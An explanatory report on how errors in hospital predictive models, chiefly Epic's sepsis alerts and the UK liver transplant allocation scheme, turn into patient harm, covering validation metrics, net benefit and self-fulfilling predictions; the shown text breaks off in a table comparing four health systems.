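# Errors and harms from predictive models in hospitals and other high-stakes settings

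## How hospitals use predictions and how a wrong one reaches a patient

A predictive model is a program that turns recorded data into a risk, a rank or a forecast about a person or a service. In hospitals, these programs mostly run inside the electronic health record, the software that stores each patient's test results, vital signs, drugs and diagnoses. Many of them recalculate as new data arrive. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals reported using them in 2024. All of them are wrong some of the time. A wrong prediction may injure nobody or may contribute to a death, depending largely on what happens between the program's output and the bedside.

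### Warning, ranking and forecasting

Hospitals use some predictive models to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. These warnings are often for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, because it can kill quickly and early treatment helps. Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, sells a sepsis model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. The model's second version, released in 2022, scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes the alert threshold, which the hospital chooses, a warning prompts staff to consider treating the patient for sepsis.

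Other models rank patients for care that is in short supply. In the UK, when an adult donor's liver becomes available after brain death and no patient in the more urgent groups needs it, a program ranks the adults on the national waiting list by "transplant benefit". NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines this as a patient's expected survival with that particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer, and if it is declined, the liver is offered to the next patient.

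Demand forecasts are about the service as a whole rather than a particular patient. The UK government reported in *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (2025) that 50 NHS organisations were using a tool that predicts how many people will come to accident and emergency departments. The tool combines past admissions, temperature forecasts and the day of the week, and managers use the result to plan shifts and bed space. It forecasts up to three weeks ahead, according to NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*. Similar models estimate how many intensive-care beds next week's operations will need, or which patients will miss an appointment. When such a forecast is too low, it affects patients who arrive on a short-staffed day or have no bed available after their operation, and their charts don't record that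 a forecast was the reason.

### One thousand encounters

The measures used to judge these models are easiest to learn from an example. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second model at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters analysed (single visits or stays) involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of those cases, the model left 83% of the other encounters unflagged. For 1,000 encounters, these rates give the following counts.

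| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Model does not flag | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 25 of 41, or 60% before the counts were rounded. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 25 of 188, or 13%.

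The positive predictive value (PPV) is low because sepsis is rare. False alerts on 17% of the many encounters without sepsis outnumber true alerts on 60% of the few with it. In a hospital where only 1.8% of encounters involve sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 11 true alerts and 167 false ones per 1,000 encounters, a PPV of 6%. So a hospital cannot assume its PPV will match another hospital's, even when the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

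AUROC, which published studies tend to report first, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Michigan model had an AUROC of 0.82, yet on the same patients it produced 163 false alerts for 25 true ones.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed rates. For example, about 10% of the people it puts at a 10% risk should turn out to have the outcome. Calibration is a property of groups, so a model that gave all 188 flagged patients a 13% risk would be well calibrated for them, even though 163 of them never developed sepsis.

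The table counts each encounter once, even though the median Michigan patient received 93 scores, and this makes the model look better. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the same Epic model at three Boston-area hospitals and counted both ways. They found 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately and judged it on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second ratio is closer to what a nurse sees on a shift.

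### From chart to treatment

Suppose a 70-year-old man with pneumonia arrives in an emergency department at night. A model calculates his sepsis score from chart entries for his age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines, procedures and past use of care. Before the model can run, someone at the hospital has to match each input to the field where that hospital records it. A bad match would feed in the wrong data for every patient. Missing entries can also make the data wrong. At Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Dutta and colleagues ran the model, the software treated an empty oxygen field as room air. If a nurse puts the man on oxygen but doesn't record it for half an hour, the software will treat him during that time as if he were breathing without extra oxygen.

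The model computes a score from these entries, based on 66 features. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, adding together the results of many small sets of yes-or-no branches. During a patient's first hour, until a complete blood count comes back, the scores vary so widely that Epic recommends discarding them. The man may therefore have no usable score in the hour when he is being examined most closely.

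The health system then sets the threshold. Epic suggested 25 for a first evaluation but leaves the final choice to each health system, which makes sense because the right threshold varies between them. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set it at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients even with no fault in the model or the data, and staff would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

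A score above the threshold can help a patient only if a clinician sees the alert. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied Epic's first sepsis model in two Houston emergency departments, where the alert appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart. Many hospitals also silence repeat alerts about a patient for a set time, which reduces interruptions. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this is probably because patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the silencing then blocks the later alert that they need.

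The clinician who sees the warning has to decide how much to trust it. At Michigan's rates, about seven in eight flagged patients do not have sepsis. She may examine the man, send blood for culture and start antibiotics, or she may dismiss the warning, and either choice can be a mistake. Even if she rightly decides to treat him, the antibiotics can be delayed because the pharmacy is slow or the nurse who should hang the drip is with another patient.

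### Kinds of error and the injuries that follow

A model misses a case when it does not flag a patient who has the outcome, as with the 16 patients in the example. In sepsis, the danger is that a missed patient gets antibiotics late. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. This association does not prove that the delay caused the deaths, but it is the main reason for wanting an early warning.

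False alarms can harm both the flagged patient and other patients. The flagged patient may receive antibiotics and fluids for a condition he does not have. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) describes a paging system that got more patients the recommended care within three hours, but doctors then often stopped the antibiotics early, and cultures often came back negative. False alarms also take staff time away from other patients. If each of the 163 false alerts takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 27 hours on them for every 1,000 encounters. Another patient may wait longer for pain relief as a result, and the model's statistics don't count that delay. Frequent false alarms also produce alert fatigue, in which staff become slower to answer all alarms, including true ones.

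A miscalibrated model may rank patients correctly by risk but give each the wrong number. Dutta and colleagues warn that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and in their data the PPV stayed at or below 50% however high they set the threshold. A doctor who read the score as a percentage would overestimate the danger and be more likely to treat unnecessarily. An underestimate would make waiting more likely. When predictions are used to rank patients, a wrong one can move a patient down the queue. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the UK liver program predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the program in its first three years, and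 it was revised in 2022.

A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing, because its target, the recorded quantity its makers trained it to predict, may differ from what its users care about. The liver program is meant to favour patients who would gain the most life from a transplant, but it counts only five years of survival because longer records were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues show how this cap disadvantages younger patients. Most recipients are expected to survive for about 4.5 of the five years. If a 30-year-old would live for three of those years without a new liver and a 65-year-old for one, the calculated benefit is 1.5 years for the younger patient and 3.5 for the older. The program ignores the decades that the 30-year-old might live after year five. BBC News, in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, reported that younger patients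 were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that the decisions are difficult and that the system saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it has saved more lives than the system it replaced, but the cap still disadvantages younger patients. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025), medical director for transplantation at NHS Blood and Transplant, announced that a committee had finished reviewing the scheme and that implementation would come next.

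Sepsis is also hard to define as a prediction target because no single test establishes who has it, so the same alert can count as correct under one definition and false under another. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

Finally, output can be late, stale or missing. In Houston, among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. A score based on this morning's blood test is stale if the patient has worsened since. Missing output is easy to overlook because studies tend to leave it out of the count. Wong and colleagues arrived at the 4.1% in the Michigan example after excluding 30% of sepsis cases. These patients met the criteria in the first hour with no blood count, so they had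 no reliable score. Including them would add roughly 18 cases to the 41, and the model would have flagged 25 of 59 in time, or 42%. Late, stale or missing output harms patients in the same way as a missed case, by delaying treatment unless someone notices the problem without the model's help.

### When an error becomes a harm

Staff usually notice sepsis that the model misses. Of the 5,433 Houston encounters with sepsis, 3,180 never set off an alert, and staff treated them anyway. Each missed alert was an error, but it harmed the patient only if the patient fared worse than they would have if the hospital had never installed the model. If the doctor would have ordered antibiotics at the same minute either way, the missed alert did no harm. Similarly, a correct alert doesn't help a patient who is already being treated. At Michigan, the true alerts tended to come early, at a median of 7.1 hours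 before the first order that showed clinicians suspected sepsis, so they could have helped. But an early alert helps only if someone acts on it, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

Staff respond to predictions differently from ward to ward. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), a systematic review, finds that published work deals inconsistently with who receives the alert, what score should prompt escalation and whether staff can manage the workload. The same false alarm may result in a nurse glancing at a monitor in one hospital and a patient receiving a course of antibiotics in another.

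The accuracy figures do not show cases of sepsis that both the model and the staff missed, where the harm could be worst. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so all 16 missed patients in the example were treated at some point. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would be wrongly counted among the 796 whom the model was right not to flag. The model may even have contributed to the staff's miss. After a year of alerts, a nurse who once checked every patient on the ward for signs of infection may check mainly those the model flags, and so miss a case she would have caught before.

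## Mathematical analysis of when a prediction does harm

Most of the patients flagged in the Michigan example do not have sepsis, but it may still be right to treat all of them, depending on how much treatment helps patients who need it and how much it harms those who don't. Weighing the two takes fairly simple arithmetic. It gets harder once a prediction changes the care patients receive, because the records then no longer show what would have happened without the prediction.

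### The risk at which acting pays

Take a patient who has a disease with probability p. If he has it, treatment makes him better off by an amount B. If he does not, treatment makes him worse off by an amount H. Treating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who needs treatment and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. If antibiotics help a patient who needs them nine times as much as they harm one who doesn't, doctors should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 10%. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the threshold rises to 20%.

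B measures the treatment's benefit, which may be small even when the disease is deadly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient at 10% risk of a heart attack, the benefit equals the harm, because the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the benefit would equal the harm at 5% risk.

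In this example, the drug prevents the same event that the model predicts, a heart attack. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the standard formula can then count the event twice, once in the probability and again in the value of treatment. They instead divide the treatment's harm by the proportion of events it prevents. For the first drug, this gives 1% / 10%, which is again 10%.

### Net benefit

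Net benefit applies the same weighing to a whole group of patients. If a model flags TP patients who have the outcome and FP patients who do not, out of n in total, then

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where p is now the threshold risk, the risk above which treatment pays. At that risk, p/(1 − p) equals H/B, so the formula charges each false alert as a fraction of a true one. At a threshold risk of 10% the fraction is one ninth.

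In the 1,000 Michigan encounters, the model produced 25 true alerts and 163 false ones. At a threshold risk of 10%, the false alerts cancel out 18.1 true ones, leaving a net benefit of 6.9 per 1,000 encounters, equivalent to finding about seven sepsis patients with no false alerts. At a threshold risk of 20%, each false alert cancels out a quarter of a true one, so the net benefit is −15.8 per 1,000, and the hospital would do better to treat none of the flagged patients.

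The net benefit is zero at a threshold risk of 13.3%, which is the model's PPV. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that in general, acting on the flags is better than treating no one exactly when the PPV exceeds the threshold risk. It is better than treating everyone exactly when the share of unflagged patients with the outcome is below the threshold risk. Of the 812 unflagged patients, 16 had sepsis, or 2%. The Michigan alert is therefore better than both alternatives only if a needed treatment does between about 6.5 and 50 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. A hospital whose ratio falls outside that range could still use the model with a different alert threshold, which would change who gets flagged.

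Miscalibration can lower a model's net benefit without changing its AUROC. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and decline a biopsy he should have. Overestimates cause low-risk patients to be flagged, and if enough of them are, treating no one becomes better than using the model.

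### Who sets H and B, and what the measure leaves out

According to *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, H and B typically come from published evidence. But patients weigh the same evidence differently. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with school-age children who wants a biopsy even at a low risk of cancer, and an older man who would accept one only at a higher risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for these differences by multiplying the treatment's harm by how strongly the patient minds it. A patient who minds it twice as much then has a threshold twice as high.

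Sepsis alerts can do little to account for such differences, since the health system usually sets one alert threshold for all patients. That choice also roughly determines how many false alerts the system will accept for each true one, even if nobody there has estimated H or B. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold risk is not based on the real harms and benefits of the action. Since an Epic score is not a percentage risk, a hospital also has to use its own records to work out what risk a given score represents.

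Net benefit also depends on how one counts alerts. A threshold risk of 10% allows nine false alerts for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues counted 6 false alerts per true one by patient and 24 by prediction, so the same model on the same patients has a positive net benefit by the first count and a negative one by the second. Neither answer is quite right, because the formula uses a single value of H for every false alert, while a repeat alert may take a minute of a nurse's attention and a first alert may lead to a course of antibiotics.

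The formula also assumes that staff can act on every flag. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) compared an Epic model with an AUROC of 0.826 to another model with an AUROC of 0.806, and found that the Epic model did worse across a range of conditions with low staff capacity. This can happen because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a team that can visit only a few patients depends on how accurate the highest scores are.

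The net benefit formula also leaves out timing. Wong and colleagues found that the median true alert came 1.4 hours before clinicians' own suspicion at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan. True alerts at both hospitals count equally toward net benefit, though those at Michigan gave staff much more time to act.

Finally, net benefit adds up gains and losses without accounting for which patients they affect. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the model flagged 32% of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but under 1% of those younger than 34. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and 35% in the younger group. Most of the unnecessary alerts were therefore for older patients, and the model was more likely to miss sepsis in younger ones.

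### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Net benefit calculations treat recorded outcomes as fixed. But hospitals use predictions to change treatment, and treatment changes outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when changing treatment in this way can harm patients while the model continues to look accurate.

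They describe a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives the therapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

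To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose each group has 100 patients, the centre treats all of them at first, and the therapy does nothing for slow tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 with slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 with fast tumours | 50 | 20 |
| Overall survival | 55% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.71 |

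When a model gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The model predicts survival, so sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours. Under the new policy, it rises from 60 of 110 to 60 of 80. Specificity is the share of those who died who had fast tumours, and it rises from 50 of 90 to 80 of 120. The AUROC therefore rises even though 30 more patients die, and anyone who checks only the AUROC will think the model has improved.

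Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients fares worse, on average, once staff act on its predictions. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. The term usually means that a prediction makes its own outcome more likely, but under their definition even a model that changes nothing is self-fulfilling.

The theorem covers a simple case in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before doctors had the model, they treated either everyone or no one. With it, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off. The proportion of patients with the feature stays the same, and the outcome is not certain in either group. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the model must be self-fulfilling. The model is harmful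 if the new policy withholds treatment from a group that benefited from it, or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts.

These conditions do not include how well the model performed on historical data. A hospital could therefore test a model carefully on past patients, get excellent results and still harm people by using it.

Because only one group's treatment changes, the AUROC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move closer together. Whether a rise or fall is good depends on which group's treatment changed, and van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities.

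| Predicted outcome, and who gets treatment | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat those most likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good outcome; treat those most likely to have it | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

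The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation, and advise against relying on it for new models.

Simulations also showed that harmful self-fulfilling models do not need unusual conditions. Such models appeared among treatments that help on average, without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations do not measure how many hospitals use such a model, but doctors do sometimes ration treatment by predicted outcome. In small cell lung cancer, for example, the Manchester score is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

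*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) explains why such mistakes are so hard to catch. Suppose doctors predict that a patient in a coma will not recover, withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The prediction caused his death if he would otherwise have recovered, but changed only how he died if he would have died anyway. It counts as correct in both cases, so nothing alerts the doctors to a mistake. The same is true of the 80 patients with fast tumours who die under the new policy. If radiotherapy itself kills no one, 50 of them would have died anyway and 30 would have lived, but nobody could tell from the charts which patients were the 30.

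### Why stable calibration is not reassuring

Checking calibration would have revealed the problem at the cancer centre, since the model predicted a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived. A hospital whose model stays well calibrated is safe in a sense, but only because using the model doesn't change outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it, either treatment has stayed the same or it has changed only for patients to whom it makes no difference. The same predictions match outcomes under both the old and new treatment policies, so those outcomes must be equal.

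A model that improves treatment will therefore lose calibration in at least one group. A hospital that withdrew every model that lost calibration would discard helpful models along with harmful ones. It would learn more by checking the direction of the change. If fewer patients die than the model predicted, it may be because staff acted on the predictions, though changes in the patients or in other parts of their care could have the same effect.

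The result applies only to models that guide treatment. A model that helps a hospital plan care, or helps a family prepare for a death, can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts.

### When success looks like failure

A good model can also appear to get worse because its warnings lead to effective treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

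Suppose a model classifies 100 patients as high-risk and 100 as low-risk, and that without warnings 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would develop low blood pressure. The model's AUROC is 0.70. If its warnings lead to treatment that cuts the number in the high-risk group from 40 to 10, the two groups have the same outcomes and the AUROC falls to 0.50. The PPV drops from 40% to 10%, so the net benefit at a threshold risk of 20% becomes negative. Someone judging the model by the usual measures would now have reason to switch it off, even though it helped prevent 30 cases.

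This also affects how to read the sepsis figures. Wong and colleagues collected their data while the alerts were live, so some of the 163 false alerts in the Michigan example could be cases of sepsis that staff prevented. Probably few were, since the sepsis rate stayed close to its historical level. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinical teams during their study.

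Ordinary care can have the same effect on data collected before a model existed. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin, which can fall when a patient is bleeding, did no better than chance, and age did far better. Doctors can treat bleeding but not age, and the researchers argue that haemoglobin looked useless because staff were already acting on it. They ask whether a clinician called to a patient with anaemia should review the oldest patient on the ward instead.

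The comparison does not prove that treatment weakened the link with death, because many patients have mild, long-standing anaemia that poses no immediate danger, and this would weaken the link too. Still, the argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace an existing warning system because a new model scored better on old records. If the existing system saved a patient, that patient appears in the records as someone who was never in danger. A model trained on those records may learn to find patients who will die regardless of treatment instead of the patients staff most need to find, those they can save.

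### Withheld treatment in intensive care

Self-fulfilling predictions are a particular risk in intensive care because doctors there regularly decide whether treatment is worth attempting. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a treatment that uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and often causes complications, so a hospital might reasonably refuse it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival.

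In the example, a model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 the hospital therefore withholds ECMO from such patients, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved a great deal in the meantime, but the hospital cannot find out because it no longer offers ECMO to these patients.

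Nobody has shown that this happened at a real hospital, but there is evidence that researchers build ECMO models in a way that cannot support the decision to start treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for ECMO patients. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model may accurately predict survival with ECMO, but the decision also depends on the patient's chances without it.

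### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem assumes a much simpler setting than a real hospital. Epic's sepsis model has 66 features rather than one, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge this and leave more complicated cases to future work. When the theorem's assumptions don't hold, their table can be wrong. Even the reassuring part of the calibration result may fail if many kinds of patient share a score, since harm to some could offset benefit to others and leave the average unchanged.

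The danger remains even without the assumption that past policy was uniform. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and was meant to identify low-risk patients who could safely recover at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because past treatment was not uniform. These patients had done well because hospitals had given them intensive care, and sending them home would probably have made their outcomes worse.

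*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a setting with a continuous feature and varying doses of treatment. Even with a correctly specified model and a simulated doctor who reasoned perfectly, a single mistaken belief could lead to worse outcomes than having no model. One example is a cancer patient predicted to live two months. Aggressive treatment might help if the model was trained on patients who had received little treatment, but comfort care would be kinder if those patients had already received the heaviest treatment available. A doctor who is wrong about the training data could choose the wrong one. Because the simulations use a simple linear setting, they show that this harm is possible but not how common it is.

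### Predicting each option, and testing the model as a treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues propose that a model meant to guide treatment should predict the outcome under each option. At the invented cancer centre, such a model would predict a 60% chance of survival for patients with slow tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast tumours, it would predict 50% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The centre could then stop giving radiotherapy to patients with slow tumours and continue giving it to those with fast ones. Survival would stay at 55%, and half of the patients would avoid the side effects. The AUROC would stay at 0.55, well below the 0.71 under the harmful policy.

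A user cannot get these numbers from an ordinary model by changing the treatment entry. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with a New Zealand model of heart disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model predicts an 11% risk over five years. If the user changes the entry to "no tablets", the predicted risk drops to 8%. The tablets are unlikely to be causing the difference. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease, and the model did not include that history.

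Correcting for such differences requires either randomised trials, which are often too small for detailed predictions, or records of every important reason doctors chose one treatment over another. Even then the predictions may be wrong. The UK liver program compares survival with and without a transplant, yet it underestimated how badly patients with cancer needed one.

The other remedy is to test the model as one would test a drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign the model to some clinicians or units and then compare patient outcomes. This measures the harm or benefit directly, regardless of how the AUROC changes. Comparing patients before and after a model is introduced is easier but less reliable, because other things in the hospital may change at the same time.

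Trials are expensive and can take years, and by the time one finishes, the hospital may want to use a newer model. Two recent papers propose ways to learn more from each trial. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) reweights data from patients who received an intervention so that the data can help estimate how well a model predicts outcomes without it. Averaging the AUROC from the two arms is biased and can favour the wrong model. *Just Trial Once* (2025) uses one trial to set upper and lower limits on the effect of a model or alert threshold that the trial did not include. The method relies on assumptions about how patients' outcomes depend on a model's accuracy. Researchers can check these assumptions against the existing trial, but they may not hold for the next model.

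## Validation studies of sepsis and deterioration models

Because trials are slow and expensive, most of the evidence about sepsis and deterioration models comes from validation studies, in which researchers compare the scores a model gave patients with what later happened to them. Researchers can then measure how well the model ranks patients, how many alerts it sends and how early the alerts come. They can't learn whether the alerts helped or hurt anyone without comparing similar patients treated with and without the model. Even the accuracy figures depend heavily on which scores researchers count and how they define sepsis, as the history of Epic's two sepsis models shows.

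### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the model used 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital stays. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

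Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). Across 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Only 183 of these 843 patients did not receive antibiotics on time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have speeded up.

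Epic told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals should tune the model before using it and that the researchers had not done so. It also said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would do better with a higher one. But the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, and the model would have caught even fewer cases at a higher threshold. Tuning might have raised the AUROC, but the study shows how the model performed as Michigan had installed it.

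The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh objected that billing varies between hospitals and that such a model learns to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them. His team used national surveillance criteria, along with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Singh thought Epic had used a different definition, not that its analysis was wrong. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that supports him, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But the Michigan figure is more useful to a hospital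 that wants to treat sepsis earlier, because clinicians don't need a warning about a patient they have already begun to treat.

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine of them. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that accuracy was lower where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in the number of alerts at the start of the pandemic.

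*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the nine hospitals with two Michigan studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each site. That is a fair point about the current model, but according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the original one in August 2025.

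### Antibiotic orders as an input

The first model used medication orders, including those for antibiotics, as inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the model's score rises in response. If the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis, the score looks like a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before it rose. Researchers call this label leakage.

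In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from scores like this one. They calculated its accuracy three times on the same 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
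| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's scores from before those orders predicted sepsis no better than chance.

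Leakage may explain only part of the drop, because earlier scores also use less data. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So the lack of early data probably explains much of the drop, and Epic's reliance on clinicians' decisions explains some of the rest.

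Timing was also a problem in the Houston emergency departments. Ostermayer and colleagues found a PPV of 31% when they counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, including before the alert, but 8% when they counted only sepsis that began within six hours after the alert. They also simulated an alert that went off at random, which had a specificity of 95.5%, about the same as the model's 95.3%. Any alert that flags only one patient in twenty will have a high specificity, so high specificity is weak evidence that such an alert works.

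### The second model at four health systems

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's organs are working measurably worse than before. Hospitals can retrain the new model on their own records.

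All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had done so. The study covered 227,091 encounters, and the researchers set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
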